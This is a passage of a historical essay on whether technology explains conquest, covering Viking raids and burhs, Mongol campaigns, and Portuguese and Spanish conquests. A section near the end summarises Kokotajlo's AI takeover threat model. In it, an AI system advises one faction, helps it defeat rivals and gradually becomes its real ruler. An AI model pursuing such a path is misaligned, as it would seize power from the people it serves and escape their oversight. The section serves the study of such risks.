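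Barrett's own explanation is that young men raided so that they could marry. Part of the evidence is that much of the loot from Britain and Ireland has turned up in women's graves in western Norway, as one would expect if raiders gave it to brides or their families. Barrett suggests that families may have killed some newborn girls, leaving too few women to marry. He presents his explanation as a hypothesis, and it has a weakness similar to the one he finds in the argument from ships. Young men in earlier centuries also wanted wealth and wives, so something else must have changed in the late eighth century. Barrett's candidates include fiercer competition between Scandinavian rulers and the arrival of Islamic silver through Russia, which may have started a kind of gold rush.

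Trade may also help explain why the raids began when they did. About three quarters of the whetstones from the 790s at one site in Ribe, a Danish market town, seem to have come from central Norway, some 1,100 kilometres away by sea. Trade along the Norwegian coast was therefore probably busy just as the raids began. Kings who profited from it had good reason to drive pirates away, and the pirates may have gone looking for easier victims overseas. This fits the graves in western Norway, though no written source from the time describes kings driving pirates out.

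The first raids came when Charlemagne and Offa, the king of Mercia in central England, were at the height of their power, so the victims' weakness is a poor explanation for the raids. Even under a strong king, raiders in a few ships could rob a monastery and leave without meeting his army.

### Fortified bridges and burhs

Since a king could not guard every beach, the Franks tried to block the rivers. In 862 Charles the Bald trapped a Viking fleet on the Marne, a tributary of the Seine, by rebuilding a bridge and posting troops on both banks. The Vikings agreed to leave. He then ordered a permanent bridge with forts across the lower Seine, near Pîtres, but the work was slow, and the fleet he paid in 866 got past before the bridge was finished.

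In 885 another large fleet passed Pîtres and reached Paris, where the city's fortified bridges stopped it. The siege lasted most of a year. The emperor, Charles the Fat, eventually arrived with an army, but he paid the Vikings instead of attacking them and let them raid Burgundy, which was in revolt. ASNC Viking Age describes how this damaged his relations with Count Odo of Paris, who played a major part in deposing him in 887. The empire then broke up for good. The Vikings had contributed to its fall, but Frankish nobles divided it among themselves.

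The English relied on burhs, which were fortified places with garrisons. King Alfred of Wessex, in southern England, defeated a Danish army at Edington in 878 and later agreed a border with its leader, Guthrum. As Muhlberger, in *Alfred*, describes, Wessex came to have about 30 burhs, with one within twenty miles of almost every place in the kingdom. A document called the Burghal Hidage sets out how many men each needed. Every pole of wall, or 16.5 feet, required four men:

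men needed = 4 × (length of wall in feet ÷ 16.5)

Each hide, a unit of land used for taxation, had to supply one man to garrison the burhs, or strongholds. Winchester's 2,400 hides supplied enough men to defend 9,900 feet of wall, which is within about 1 per cent of the actual length of its walls. *Wisdom Is Welcome Wherever It Comes From* (Grynaviski and Steinsson, 2023) gives a total of 27,071 men in 30 burhs. The Conversation gives 33 burhs and puts the garrisons at about 6 per cent of the population.

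That is an average of 800 to 900 men per place. A large fleet could still outnumber any one garrison, but the garrison had walls and could expect help. Alfred also split his field army into halves that served in turn. When a new Viking army attacked in 892, the English repeatedly besieged it in its camps and sometimes cut it off from its ships. But in 893 one English force went home mid-siege because its term of service had ended. Still, by 896 the Vikings had given up. Those with property in England went home, and the rest sailed away to raid along the Seine.

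It is less clear how much of this was Alfred's doing. His reputation owes a lot to his biographer Asser, who worked at his court. The Conversation reports that the planned streets of Winchester, which historians once credited to Alfred, probably date from between 840 and 880, perhaps before he became king in 871. Worcester's streets date from about a century after his death. Many burhs reused Roman walls or Iron Age hill forts, and the kingdom of Mercia had begun to organise its defences in the eighth century. The Burghal Hidage dates from the early tenth century, when Alfred's son Edward was king, so its garrison figures may not describe the army that fought in 892.

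These doubts are more about how much credit Alfred deserves than about whether the burhs worked. They also suggest that the countermeasure took several generations to develop. Once it was in place, Edward and his successors used burhs to advance into the Danelaw, and the last Scandinavian king of York lost power in 954.

### Why England fell in 1016

By 991 England had more fortified towns than in Alfred's time and one of the most effective governments in Europe. It still paid the Danes more than the Franks ever had. According to the Anglo-Saxon Chronicle, the payments rose from 10,000 pounds in 991 to 48,000 in 1012, although some historians doubt the larger figures.

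In 1013 King Sweyn of Denmark came to take the English throne instead of raiding, and King Æthelred fled abroad. Sweyn died a few months later and Æthelred returned, but Sweyn's son Cnut invaded in 1015. Burhs had worked against raiders because raiders had to leave before help arrived. Cnut meant to stay, so he could spend months winning over English nobles or wearing them down.

Æthelred had also come to depend on Scandinavian soldiers. In 1012 he hired a permanent fleet, manned mostly by Scandinavians, and introduced a tax to pay for it. According to Medieval.eu, allies of Æthelred went over to Cnut with 60 ships or more after Cnut arrived. Eadric, the most powerful English noble, also changed sides. Æthelred died in April 1016. London's walls held against Cnut's sieges that year, but Æthelred's son Edmund lost a decisive battle in October after Eadric, who had rejoined the English, fled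 the field. Edmund agreed to divide the kingdom with Cnut. He died in November, and Cnut took all of it.

Ships made the invasion possible, but the defections and the two royal deaths do more to explain why it succeeded when earlier ones had failed. English centralisation may even have helped Cnut, because whoever took the crown also took a working system of taxes and mints. Ireland had many kings and no such system, and the Vikings never conquered more than parts of it.

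### What the conquerors copied

Grynaviski and Steinsson argue that the victorious Scandinavians copied the institutions of the peoples they defeated, as the Mongols later did in China. Political scientists often assume instead that war spreads strong institutions because the losers copy the winners or disappear. Grynaviski and Steinsson compare Denmark, Norway, Sweden and Iceland from 800 to 1300. All four started without cities or strong central governments. Denmark and Norway, which fought and settled in England, built strong monarchies. Sweden, whose people mostly went east to regions without developed states, built one much later. Iceland did little raiding and had no central government until Norway absorbed it in the thirteenth century.

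Scandinavian kings also appear to have copied the English directly. In the late tenth century King Harald Bluetooth of Denmark built ring-shaped fortresses that resembled English burhs. Cnut's Danish coins used English designs, and the first men to expand minting for him in Denmark were probably English. King Haakon of Norway, who grew up at the English court, is thought to have introduced a naval levy like the English one. Grynaviski and Steinsson find no sign that Denmark copied the Franks when Charlemagne threatened it around 800, as it should have if fear of a stronger neighbour had driven these reforms.

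That last point goes too far, because Frankish annals record that a Danish king ordered a rampart built across southern Jutland in 808. Four countries are also a small sample, and Norway does not fit neatly, because its coinage followed its king's eight years in the Byzantine Empire, not a conquest of England. Missionaries were spreading ideas about government at the same time. But the evidence from coins and moneyers is strong and hard to explain without English influence.

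The same evidence also weakens their claim that "stateless" Vikings conquered the most advanced state in Europe. Harald built his fortresses a generation before Sweyn and Cnut took England. By the time Denmark won in 1016, it had already borrowed from the kingdom it defeated and was much better organised than the war bands that had failed against Alfred.

Cnut's victory was the Vikings' greatest, but even after it the leading power in western Europe was the German empire, not Denmark. Cnut was a guest when the empire's ruler, Conrad II, was crowned in Rome in 1027. Cnut died in 1035 and his last surviving son in 1042, and the English throne went back to a son of Æthelred.

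## Did the horse let the Mongols and other steppe peoples outmatch settled empires?

The steppe is a belt of grassland that runs from the Black Sea to Manchuria, with an outlying plain in Hungary. Most of it was too dry or too cold for farming, so its people herded sheep, cattle and horses and moved with the seasons. From about 1000 BC they rode south to raid the farming empires, which often paid them to stop. In 1206 Chinggis (Genghis) Khan united the tribes of Mongolia. By 1279 his successors ruled China, Persia and most of what is now European Russia.

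### How mounted archery worked

Mongol soldiers rode ponies about 127 centimetres tall that weighed some 270 kilograms. According to *Mongol Warfare and the Creation of the Mongol Empire*, such a pony tires quickly under more than about 45 kilograms, which is less than a grown man weighs. Each soldier therefore needed several ponies so that he could switch when one tired. The historian Timothy May, in *The Chinggis Exchange*, puts the usual number at three to five. Larger, grain-fed horses were faster and stronger, but the ponies had more endurance and lived on grass, so a Mongol army did not have to carry fodder. In an emergency the soldiers could also eat the ponies, each of which fed about 200 men for a day.

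The main weapon was the composite bow, made of layers of wood, horn and sinew and short enough to use in the saddle. It could shoot more than 300 metres, but archers usually came closer so that their arrows would pierce mail. In one common attack, waves of riders galloped at the enemy while shooting, loosed a last arrow from 40 to 50 metres away and turned back before anyone could reach them. With fresh ponies they could keep this up for hours.

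Herders rode and hunted from childhood, so nearly every grown man could fight. Farmers were worse at pursuit because they were not used to long rides and could not leave their fields for long (Rossabi 1994, *All the Khan's Horses*). A settled army that did march into the steppe found no cities or crops to seize, and the herders could retreat until the army ran out of food. The herders therefore lost much less strength over distance than their enemies did.

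Rossabi describes how this worked in 1223, when a Mongol force of 20,000 met a Russian army of 80,000. These figures are doubtful, as medieval figures usually are. The Mongols pretended to flee for more than a week, until the Russians were spread out over a long distance, and then turned on the leading troops at the Kalka River. By Lanchester's square law, if the Russians arrived in four equal groups, one after another, each Mongol had to be only four times as effective as a Russian for the two sides to be evenly matched, instead of sixteen times if the Russians had all arrived together.

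### How many Mongols faced how many Chinese

*Deep Ditches and Well-built Walls* (Pow 2012) cites an estimate that there were perhaps 700,000 Mongols when Chinggis Khan died in 1227. China had at least a hundred times as many people, divided between two states. The Jin dynasty in the north counted about 50 million people in its 1207 census. The Song dynasty in the south registered more than 12 million households in 1223, or about 60 million people, assuming five per household. Both counts probably missed many people who were avoiding taxes.

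The sizes of the armies are less certain. Rossabi writes that Chinggis Khan never commanded more than 200,000 men. If half the Mongols were male and three in five of those were of fighting age, there were about 210,000 possible soldiers, and an all-Mongol army of 200,000 would have needed nearly all of them. The Jin and the Song probably had several hundred thousand soldiers each, but official rolls included men who could not fight or did not exist. If the two states had a million soldiers between them, the Mongols were outnumbered about 150 to one in population but only five to one in soldiers.

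Later Mongol armies were so large that many of their soldiers must have come from conquered peoples. Pow reports an estimate of 130,000 warriors for the western campaign that began in 1236, and an account that twice as many went to fight the Song. The total of 390,000 is more than half the number of Mongol men, women and children in 1227, though the troop figures are probably too high.

### What horses did to military technology

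The Mongols were late users of an old technology, so its effects are easier to judge over thousands of years. Turchin, Hoyer and colleagues (2021), in *Rise of the war machines*, assembled data on 373 past societies in 35 regions, from the Neolithic to the Industrial Revolution. For each society they recorded whether it used each of 46 military technologies, including metals, projectiles, armour, transport animals and fortifications. They combined these into one score and looked for whatever best predicted a region's score a century later. In outline, their equation is

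score now = a + b × (score a century ago) − c × (score a century ago)² + effects of other factors a century ago

The squared term allows growth to slow as the score rises. The other factors in the best-fitting version had these effects, measured in standard deviations so that they are comparable:

| Factor a century earlier | Effect on the score |
|---|---|
| Iron and cavalry | 0.047 |
| World population | 0.039 |
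| Similar language to societies with high scores | 0.037 |
| Closeness to the Silk Routes | 0.027 |
| Farm yields | 0.020 |

The numbers look small because each covers only one century, and gains carry over into the next. Iron and cavalry spread through mostly the same places, so Turchin and colleagues combined them into one measure, which predicted the score better than either alone. The score itself included metals and animals, which could have made the finding circular, but they got essentially the same result when they left those out.

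A society's population, territory and government sophistication had no detectable effect on its later military technology, so a great power could not rely on its size to stay ahead in weapons. The regions with the highest technology scores tended to lie just south of the steppe. But the scores show only which technologies a society used, not how many soldiers had them or who won. Turchin and colleagues also caution that some factor they did not measure may be the real cause.

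### How nomads made settled empires larger

In *Retrodicting the rise, spread, and fall of large-scale states*, Bennett (2022) simulated farming states and nomads in Europe, Asia and North Africa from 1500 BC to AD 1500. The farming states take land from each other and break up in civil wars when they have more warriors than their land can support.

1. At first about 50 nomadic tribes occupy the steppe and threaten nobody.
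2. In 1000 BC the tribes north of the Black and Caspian Seas begin to use cavalry. It spreads at about 10 kilometres a year and takes some 500 years to reach every tribe.
3. A tribe with cavalry can demand payment from any state that has at least a tenth of its territory within 200 kilometres of the steppe.
4. The threatened states make their armies more efficient, and so do the states next to them. They can then conquer and hold more land.
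5. Once the states within a tribe's reach have more than about 6 million people, tribes join together in a confederation that can strike 550 kilometres from the steppe. The states respond by becoming more efficient again.

Efficiency here means the number of fighting men that one supply officer can support over 100 kilometres, which Bennett calls s. Supply officers need supplies too, so the number of men left to fight falls quickly with distance. In a simplified version of the rule,

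share of the army left to fight = (s ÷ (1 + s))^(kilometres ÷ 100)

In the model, farming states start with an efficiency, s, of 1.1, while a tribe with cavalry has 1.4 and a confederation has up to 2.1. Of 10,000 men sent 500 kilometres, about 390 would be left to fight at an s of 1.1, and about 1,430 at 2.1. An empire that nearly doubles its efficiency can therefore put more than three times as many fighters on a distant border.

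Across 32 runs, the simulation accounted for 73 per cent of the variation in where large states stood over the 3,000 years, compared with 60 to 65 per cent for earlier models. When Bennett removed the nomadic threat, very large states did not form. He also let all states improve gradually as world population grew, but then they were equally strong and none could dominate.

For most of two thousand years, steppe cavalry could force a great power to pay them, but the threat they posed also pushed farming states to organise and expand into larger empires. China's Han dynasty, for example, was one of the largest states in the world when it paid the Xiongnu, a steppe confederation, in luxury goods and trade concessions.

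Bennett chose several of the simulation's settings, including the 200-kilometre zone and the threshold of 6 million people, because they reproduced the historical pattern, so the good fit is weaker evidence than it seems. The simulation also produces too few states in Europe after AD 500, and the states are too large. It isn't independent support for Turchin's work, because it tests one of his ideas and Bennett co-authored the 2021 study.

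Nomads and farming states in the simulation never conquer each other, so it also cannot explain how nomads such as the Mongols came to rule China.

### Why the conquests came so late

Mounted archery was about two thousand years old in 1206, and riding was older. Librado, Khan and colleagues (2021), in *The origins and spread of domestic horses from the Western Eurasian steppes*, used 273 ancient horse genomes to trace modern domestic horses to the lower Volga-Don region, from which they spread rapidly after about 2000 BC. They rejected the common view that riders had led a great migration from the steppe into Europe a thousand years earlier. Anthony, Trautmann and Heyd (2026), in *Horse genetics, archaeology, and the beginning of riding*, disagree, partly because some skeletons from the time of that migration show wear typical of habitual riding. On either view, horses had been available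 for thousands of years, so they cannot explain why the Mongol conquests began in the thirteenth century. Barrett argues similarly against ships as the cause of the Viking raids.

Steppe armies had also used units of ten, a hundred and a thousand for centuries before Chinggis Khan, though people credit him with the system. In the Qalam interview *War and Peace in the Mongol Empire*, May argues that his real innovation was to reorganise the whole of society this way. He broke up or demoted the old leading families and gave many commands to commoners who had proved their ability. Earlier confederations had often split when a leader died and his relatives fought to succeed him. An army whose officers owed their positions to the khan was less likely to break up along tribal lines.

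Discipline and planning also improved. Before a war, Mongol leaders met to choose commanders and agree on a timetable. Their columns marched separately, which made them faster and easier to feed, and scouts kept them in touch so that they could combine against one enemy army. Viking fleets also concentrated their forces, but the Mongols did it on land and with whole armies. Frederick II, the Holy Roman Emperor, studied reports of the Mongols in 1241 and concluded that their obedience was the key to their success.

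The relay post, a chain of stations where messengers changed horses, did more to hold the Mongol empire together than to start its conquests. It let the khan send orders across Asia far faster than an army could march. But Chinggis Khan's son Ögödei organised it as an empire-wide system in the 1230s, after the Mongols had defeated the Jin in many battles and overrun Central Asia.

A wetter climate may have helped the Mongols. *Climatic and environmental aspects of the Mongol withdrawal from Hungary in 1242* (Büntgen and Di Cosmo, 2016) reports a shift to somewhat wetter conditions in Mongolia after 1206. More rain would have meant more grass, and so more horses. But the shift came after Chinggis Khan had united the tribes, so it cannot explain how he united them. There must also have been other wet periods in the previous two thousand years that produced no such empire.

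### How the Mongols learned to take cities

At first the Mongols had little idea how to capture a walled city. In 1209 they besieged the capital of Xi Xia, a kingdom in north-western China, and built a dike to flood it, but the dike burst and flooded their own camp. Xi Xia agreed to pay tribute but would not supply troops. The Mongols attacked the Jin in 1211, and an arrow wounded Chinggis Khan at a siege the next year. In 1214 hunger and disease in his camp outside Zhongdu, now Beijing, helped persuade him to make peace. The city fell in 1215, after the emperor had moved his court south and a blockade had starved those who remained.

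By then the Mongols were recruiting Chinese engineers, and they had set up a corps of catapult operators in 1214. May told Qalam that by the time they invaded the Khwarazmian Empire in Central Asia a few years later, some Mongols were designing siege works and commanding engineers themselves. The Mongols also forced captured civilians to fill moats and haul stones, so each conquest supplied labour for the next.

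The Jin were badly divided. Their rulers were Jurchens from Manchuria, who had conquered northern China in the previous century and kept many Chinese and Khitans, another northern people, out of high office. A general killed the emperor in 1213, and by 1219 rebels controlled the eastern province of Shandong. Local lords defected to the Mongols with their troops, and according to Pow, the Mongols rewarded them with high commands and large territories. The Song helped the Mongols destroy the Jin in 1234, but were fighting the Mongols themselves within a year.

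The Mongols needed another 45 years to conquer the Song, whose rivers and rice fields hindered cavalry. From 1242 the Song commander in the western province of Sichuan built fortresses on cliffs above the rivers. In 1259 the Great Khan Möngke died while besieging one of them, Diaoyucheng. Sources differ on whether he died of disease or a wound. The fortress surrendered only in 1279, after the rest of the country had fallen.

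Möngke's brother Khubilai instead built a river fleet, on the advice of a Song officer who had changed sides, and in 1268 his army besieged Xiangyang, a city on a tributary of the Yangzi. The siege dragged on until Muslim engineers from the Middle East arrived with the counterweight trebuchet, a catapult that used a heavy box of stones to swing its arm. May estimates that it could throw 90 kilograms nearly 300 metres, while the older kind, which men pulled with ropes, threw 50 kilograms about 150 metres. Pow writes of stones ten times as heavy as before, so the size of the improvement is uncertain. The new machines broke the walls of the city on the opposite bank, and Xiangyang surrendered in 1273.

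The use of conquered people was probably the most important change after 1206, because nothing else could make up for the shortage of Mongols. By the time Khubilai attacked the Song, he had the soldiers, taxes and craftsmen of northern China, though decades of war had greatly reduced its population. So 700,000 herders did not defeat 60 million farmers on their own. Horse archers won the steppe and the early battles in the north, but Khubilai took the south largely with infantry, ships and artillery.

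The Mongols conquered the great powers of Asia and briefly replaced them. But their empire had split into rival states by the 1260s, and Chinese rebels drove Khubilai's successors out of China in 1368. The Mongols had ruled the whole country for 89 years.

### Why the Mongols stopped in Syria

The Mongols took Syria in 1260, but most of their army soon left. The Mamluks, a military caste of former slaves who ruled Egypt, defeated the rest at Ayn Jalut. Historians have often blamed the withdrawal on a lack of grass. Hülegü, the Mongol commander, wrote that his army had used up most of the food and fodder in the area, but also that the Mongols normally spent the summer in cooler highlands.

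May told Qalam that he finds the pasture argument "somewhat unconvincing", because the Mongols had dealt with similar shortages elsewhere. He gives more weight to each side's priorities. The Mongols of Persia were usually fighting other Mongols and attacked the Mamluks when they had time, while the Mamluks expected death or slavery if they lost. This is the difference in will that Long describes, though here both sides were formidable.

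Grass still mattered, because the Mamluks burned pasture along the frontier so that a large Mongol army could not feed its horses. They also set up rapid communications so that their own troops could gather quickly. Mamluk soldiers trained all their lives, wore heavier armour than most Mongols and could shoot from horseback. Many were Kipchaks, from the steppe north of the Black Sea. The Mongols had conquered the Kipchaks and flooded the slave markets with captives, some of whom became soldiers in the Mamluk army that defeated the Mongols.

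### Why they left Hungary

In April 1241 one Mongol army defeated the Poles and their allies at Liegnitz, and two days later another destroyed the Hungarian army at Mohi. By the spring of 1242 the Mongols were leaving. The traditional explanation is that Ögödei had died in December 1241 and that his nephew Batu, who led the invasion, had to go home to help choose a successor. But Batu settled on the lower Volga and never went back to Mongolia. Wilson (2026) adds in *Conquest and Withdrawal*, a review of Pow's recent book on the invasion, that news of the death probably could not have reached Hungary before the withdrawal began.

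The historian Denis Sinor proposed in 1972 that Hungary had too little grass. He reckoned that a horse needed 120 acres of pasture a year, so that the Hungarian plain could feed 205,920 horses. With three horses each, that would support

205,920 ÷ 3 = 68,640 riders

even if no other animal grazed there. The result depends heavily on the 120 acres, which Sinor took from American horse breeders. If the smaller Mongol ponies needed half as much, the plain could have fed the horses of about 137,000 riders, slightly more than the estimated size of Batu's entire army.

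Pow has a better objection. Rogerius, a churchman whom the Mongols captured, mentioned no shortage, although he worked for an official in charge of fodder and livestock and attended weekly meetings about supplies. The Mongols also left just as the spring grass was coming up.

Büntgen and Di Cosmo revived the environmental argument in 2016 by suggesting that a cold, wet start to 1242 had turned much of the plain into marsh. Pinke, Ferenczi and colleagues, in *Climate of doubt*, found too little evidence that this influenced the decision to leave. Pow was one of those colleagues, so this was not an independent assessment. Büntgen and Di Cosmo answered the criticism in *Reply to 'Climate of doubt'* (2017), and the dispute remains open.

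Pow's own explanation in 2012 was fortifications. The Mongols occupied 29 Hungarian counties, each with a central castle, usually of earth and timber. Only six of these castles survived, five of them on high ground. Hungary also had ten stone castles of a newer western type, and the five deep in occupied territory all survived. Germany, France and Italy had many more such castles and far larger populations. Mongol commanders often led assaults on walls in person, so the army could also lose its leaders in a siege.

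These numbers are better evidence of which castles survived than of why Batu left. Five is a small sample, and most of the stone castles stood on hills, so it is hard to separate the effects of stone and height. The Mongols may not have tried very hard to take some of these castles. They also captured much larger walled cities in China, though that required decades of fighting and a great many Chinese troops.

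Pow later clarified that he thought the Mongols could still fight in Europe, but that their leaders judged that going on, or even staying, would be too draining or too risky. According to Wilson, Pow's recent book combines several causes, including losses in battle, difficult sieges and exhaustion after years of campaigning, and argues that the Mongols meant to return with a larger army. The break-up of their empire prevented this. A combination of causes fits the evidence better than any single one, although no surviving source records Batu's reasons. Meanwhile, the Hungarians and Poles built more stone fortresses in hard-to-reach places, much as the Song had done in Sichuan.

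### How Russia and the Qing ended steppe power

Settled peoples near the steppe also learned to fight like their enemies. Under Mongol rule, Russian nobles took up the composite bow, the curved sabre and armour made of small overlapping plates. Moscow copied the relay post under Ivan III in the late fifteenth century. These changes made Russia a better match for its nomadic neighbours but gave it no clear advantage over them.

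Firearms eventually ended the steppe peoples' military advantage, but slowly. At Chaldiran in 1514, Ottoman field cannon defeated the Safavids of Persia, whose armies relied on horse archers. May treats this battle as the end of the horse archer's dominance. Guns were less useful on the open steppe, where men on foot could not catch riders and cannon were hard to move. Ivan IV of Russia created a corps of musketeers in the sixteenth century, but in the south they mainly defended a chain of forts against raids. For fighting in the open, Russia used Cossacks, who were frontier horsemen, and cavalry from steppe peoples such as the Tatars and Kalmyks.

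Bennett credits Russia's success to gunpowder weapons on horseback, but only in passing. May's more detailed account suggests that forts and allied horsemen were responsible for much of it. As the forts moved south, farmers could settle behind them, and the nomads lost both pasture and raiding targets. In 1783, Russia annexed the Crimean Khanate, the last of the Mongol successor states on its southern border.

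At the other end of the steppe, the Qing dynasty, whose Manchu rulers had taken Beijing in 1644, fought the Dzungars, a western Mongol people. The Qing had cannon, but the Dzungars had guns too, and the harder problem for the Qing was food. In 1696 the Kangxi emperor sent armies across the Gobi desert and defeated the Dzungar leader, Galdan. Some of the Qing troops nearly starved on the way, and none could stay long.

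His grandson, the Qianlong emperor, had a much larger supply system in the 1750s. Officials bought grain in north-western China and moved it to depots along the route, so that armies could remain on the steppe for years instead of months. The Dzungars could no longer rely on retreating and waiting for the enemy to run out of food. They were also fighting each other over the succession, and one of their leading nobles, Amursana, guided the Qing army in before turning against it. By 1759 the Qing had conquered the Dzungars' lands, and smallpox and Qing troops had killed most of the Dzungar people.

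## Did ocean-going ships and guns let small European forces defeat empires?

In 1498 Vasco da Gama reached India by sailing round Africa. Within 35 years small European forces had seized ports around the Indian Ocean and overthrown the rulers of the two largest empires in the Americas. By 1800, when the Industrial Revolution had barely begun, Europeans controlled about 35 per cent of the world's land (Hoffman, *Why Did Europe Conquer the World?*, 2015). In *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* (2020), the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo used the early conquests to argue that a small force needs only a modest lead to take over a large society. Historians disagree about how large the Europeans' lead was and how small their forces were.

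### Portugal in the Indian Ocean

Portugal had little more than a million people. It planned to seize the ports that controlled Asian trade but not the countries behind them. Afonso de Albuquerque helped draw up this plan in 1506 and later carried it out as governor.

Sharman's *Gunboat Diplomacy* credits Portuguese ships with three advantages over Asian ships. They carried cannon heavy enough to sink an enemy, while Asian gunners mostly used lighter guns to kill crews. Their hulls were built to survive the North Atlantic, so the lighter guns did them little harm. They could also sail closer to the wind, which let their captains choose when to fight. A squadron could therefore hole the ships of a much larger fleet at the waterline before any got close enough to board. The Portuguese lost most of this advantage near the shore and in rivers, where Asian and African forces beat them fairly often.

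Albuquerque seldom had more than about 2,000 Portuguese soldiers. The figures for his main attacks are approximate, and those for the defenders come mostly from Portuguese writers, who had reason to exaggerate.

| Attack | Albuquerque's force | Defenders | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hormuz, 1507 | 6 ships, about 500 men | 15,000 or more | The king agreed to pay tribute, but some of Albuquerque's captains deserted and he had to leave |
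| Goa, November 1510 | About 30 ships, 1,700 Portuguese and some Indian allies | 8,000–10,000 | Captured, after he had taken it and lost it earlier that year |
| Malacca, 1511 | About 17 ships, 1,000 men including a few hundred Indians | About 20,000 | Captured |
| Aden, 1513 | About 20 ships, more than 1,000 Portuguese and some Indian allies | Unknown | Failed when the scaling ladders broke |
| Hormuz, 1515 | 27 ships, 1,500 Portuguese and 700 Indians | Little resistance | Captured |

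At Malacca, on the strait between the Indian Ocean and the South China Sea, the Portuguese used pikes to turn back war elephants, then built a European-style fortress. Such forts were very hard to take as long as ships could bring in food and soldiers. According to Hoffman, Malacca's survived a siege in 1568 by a force ten times as large as the Portuguese and their allies. Ships let the Portuguese fight far from home without losing much of their strength, but only along the coast.

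The ports let Portugal sell protection, mainly from its own navy. Merchants in the Indian Ocean had to buy a Portuguese pass, and a ship without one risked capture or sinking. Sharman reports that in 1518 the king earned more from spices than from the whole of Portugal. But he never had enough ships to enforce the pass system everywhere.

Portugal therefore extracted payment from merchants and coastal rulers and conquered some ports, but it did not conquer any of Asia's great powers. Even Bijapur, the Indian sultanate that lost the valuable harbour of Goa to Portugal, survived for another 176 years.

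### Cortés and Pizarro

Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men, a few cannon and 13 horses. The Aztec Empire had several million people, perhaps 200,000 of them in its capital, Tenochtitlan, on an island in a lake. Cortés entered the city as a guest and took the emperor, Moctezuma, hostage. In the summer of 1520 the Aztecs drove the Spaniards out with heavy losses.

Cortés came back the next year with 904 Europeans and some 75,000 Indigenous allies, by Hoffman's figures, so about one soldier in 84 on his side was European. Kokotajlo gives ranges of 80,000 to 200,000 allies and 80,000 to 300,000 Aztec warriors, who had 400 boats. Tenochtitlan's only links to the shore were narrow causeways, where Aztec archers in canoes could shoot at attackers from both sides. Cortés had 13 small galleys, called brigantines, which were built some fifty miles away and carried to the lake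 in pieces. They beat the canoes, protected the men on the causeways and cut off the city's food. The city fell after a three-month siege.

Francisco Pizarro invaded the Inca Empire in 1532 with 167 men and, at first, no allies. The empire was larger than the Aztecs' and had just been through a civil war. Pizarro invited the winner, Atahualpa, to a meeting at Cajamarca and ambushed him. The Spaniards crushed an imperial bodyguard of 5,000 to 6,000 and captured Atahualpa, who paid a ransom of 13 tons of silver and more than 6 tons of gold before Pizarro had him executed.

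Atahualpa's guard outnumbered the Spaniards at Cajamarca by about 33 to 1. By Lanchester's linear law, each Spaniard had to be 33 times as effective as an Inca guard to match them, and by the square law about 1,100 times. But Lanchester's equations assume that both sides came to fight. Many of Atahualpa's attendants had come for a ceremony with few weapons, and the main Inca army, camped nearby, did not join in. Using the equations to estimate the effect of steel weapons would therefore overstate it, because much of the Spanish advantage came from surprise.

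Guns probably helped less. In a later talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, Kokotajlo says that an arquebus, the musket of the time, took two minutes to reload and that the Spaniards mostly fought with swords. Horses gave them a greater advantage, because the Incas had no cavalry and Pizarro's riders could scatter foot soldiers and cut them down. In 1536 another 190 Spaniards held Cuzco for a year against more than 100,000 Incas, though Hoffman says in a footnote that they had native help.

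Both expeditions ended in conquest, but it is less clear that a small power had beaten a great one. Castile, the largest of the Spanish kingdoms, had perhaps four million people, not vastly fewer than the Aztec Empire. However, the expeditions were tiny and had little backing from Castile. Cortés had set out in defiance of the governor of Cuba, who sent a larger force to arrest him. Cortés defeated that force and recruited the survivors.

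### Kokotajlo's lesson for AI

Kokotajlo answers the common argument that a dangerous AI system would start out in a laboratory with very few resources, so it could take over the world only if its technology or intelligence was far enough ahead to outweigh everyone else combined. He replies that Cortés, Pizarro and Albuquerque took over large regions within a few years with a tiny share of the world's resources. They knew little about the places they invaded, they quarrelled with their own side, and their technology was better but not overwhelmingly so.

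Kokotajlo doesn't think the technology was enough by itself. He doubts that 500 local warriors would have conquered Mexico if Cortés had given them his equipment, trained them and gone home. He guesses that the Spaniards and Portuguese were also better at strategy and diplomacy because they had more experience of invading unfamiliar places. Spain had already taken the Canary Islands, and Pizarro could copy Cortés's capture of Moctezuma. Atahualpa had never dealt with anyone who would kidnap an emperor in front of his army.

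In the talk, Kokotajlo describes conquest as a process of persuading people to obey. An invader wins a small battle, gains allies from it and uses them in the next one. An AI system could do something similar by advising one group of people, helping it defeat the others and gradually becoming that group's real ruler. On this view, the AI system could start without a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate all rivals, and gain one by the end of the process.

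Kokotajlo's description of the technology suits the Indian Ocean better than the Americas. He points out that many Spaniards swapped their metal armour for Aztec cloth armour, which was more comfortable and almost as good. But the Aztecs had nothing close to a horse, a steel sword or a ship with cannon. The gap may have been modest compared with the one between muskets and machine guns, but still enormous in a hand-to-hand fight.

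### Smallpox and Indigenous armies

Disease was the objection that troubled Kokotajlo most. Smallpox reached Tenochtitlan in late 1520 and killed Moctezuma's successor and a large part of the population, while most of the Spaniards were immune. Kokotajlo at first conceded that his conclusion might hold only in times of chaos, but withdrew this after reading three long histories.

The timing of the smallpox epidemic supports both sides. Cortés won over the city-state of Tlaxcala, his most important ally, in 1519, before smallpox arrived, so the epidemic can't explain that alliance. But the Aztecs threw him out before the epidemic and could not stop him after it. He also returned with brigantines and many more allies, so it is impossible to tell how he would have done if only one of these had changed.

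Hoffman gives further reasons to doubt that disease was decisive. It killed Cortés's allies as well as his enemies, although he could replace leaders who died with men loyal to him. Enough Aztec warriors survived to make the siege long and bitter. In Peru an epidemic killed the previous emperor and helped to start the civil war, but it may not have been smallpox, which probably had not yet arrived. Hoffman also argues that populations normally recover from new diseases, even after repeated epidemics. The population of Mexico and Peru kept falling partly because war and forced labour broke up families. Some of the collapse therefore resulted from the conquest and cannot explain it.

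The allies are a stronger reason not to credit the victory to a few hundred Spaniards. *Exorcising the Ghosts of Prescott from Conquest Historiography* (Dyck, 2024) reviews eight recent books and finds that historians have largely stopped asking how a handful of men beat huge empires, because they consider the question misleading. Stefan Rinke, who wrote one of the eight, sees the fall of Tenochtitlan as the climax of a larger war between Mesoamerican peoples. The Tlaxcalans used the Spaniards to bring down an old enemy. Matthew Restall, another historian covered in the review, now regrets using the term "native allies", since it was often local leaders who recruited the Spaniards.

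Hoffman has a good answer to part of this. The Tlaxcalans and others could not defeat the Aztecs by themselves. They joined Cortés because his men could break the Aztec line and let their own far more numerous warriors through, so the alliance is evidence that the weapons worked. But Cortés could not have taken the city without them either. If each side needed the other, nobody can say what share of the victory belonged to Spanish technology, and comparing 904 men with an empire is misleading, because those men tipped the balance between much larger forces.

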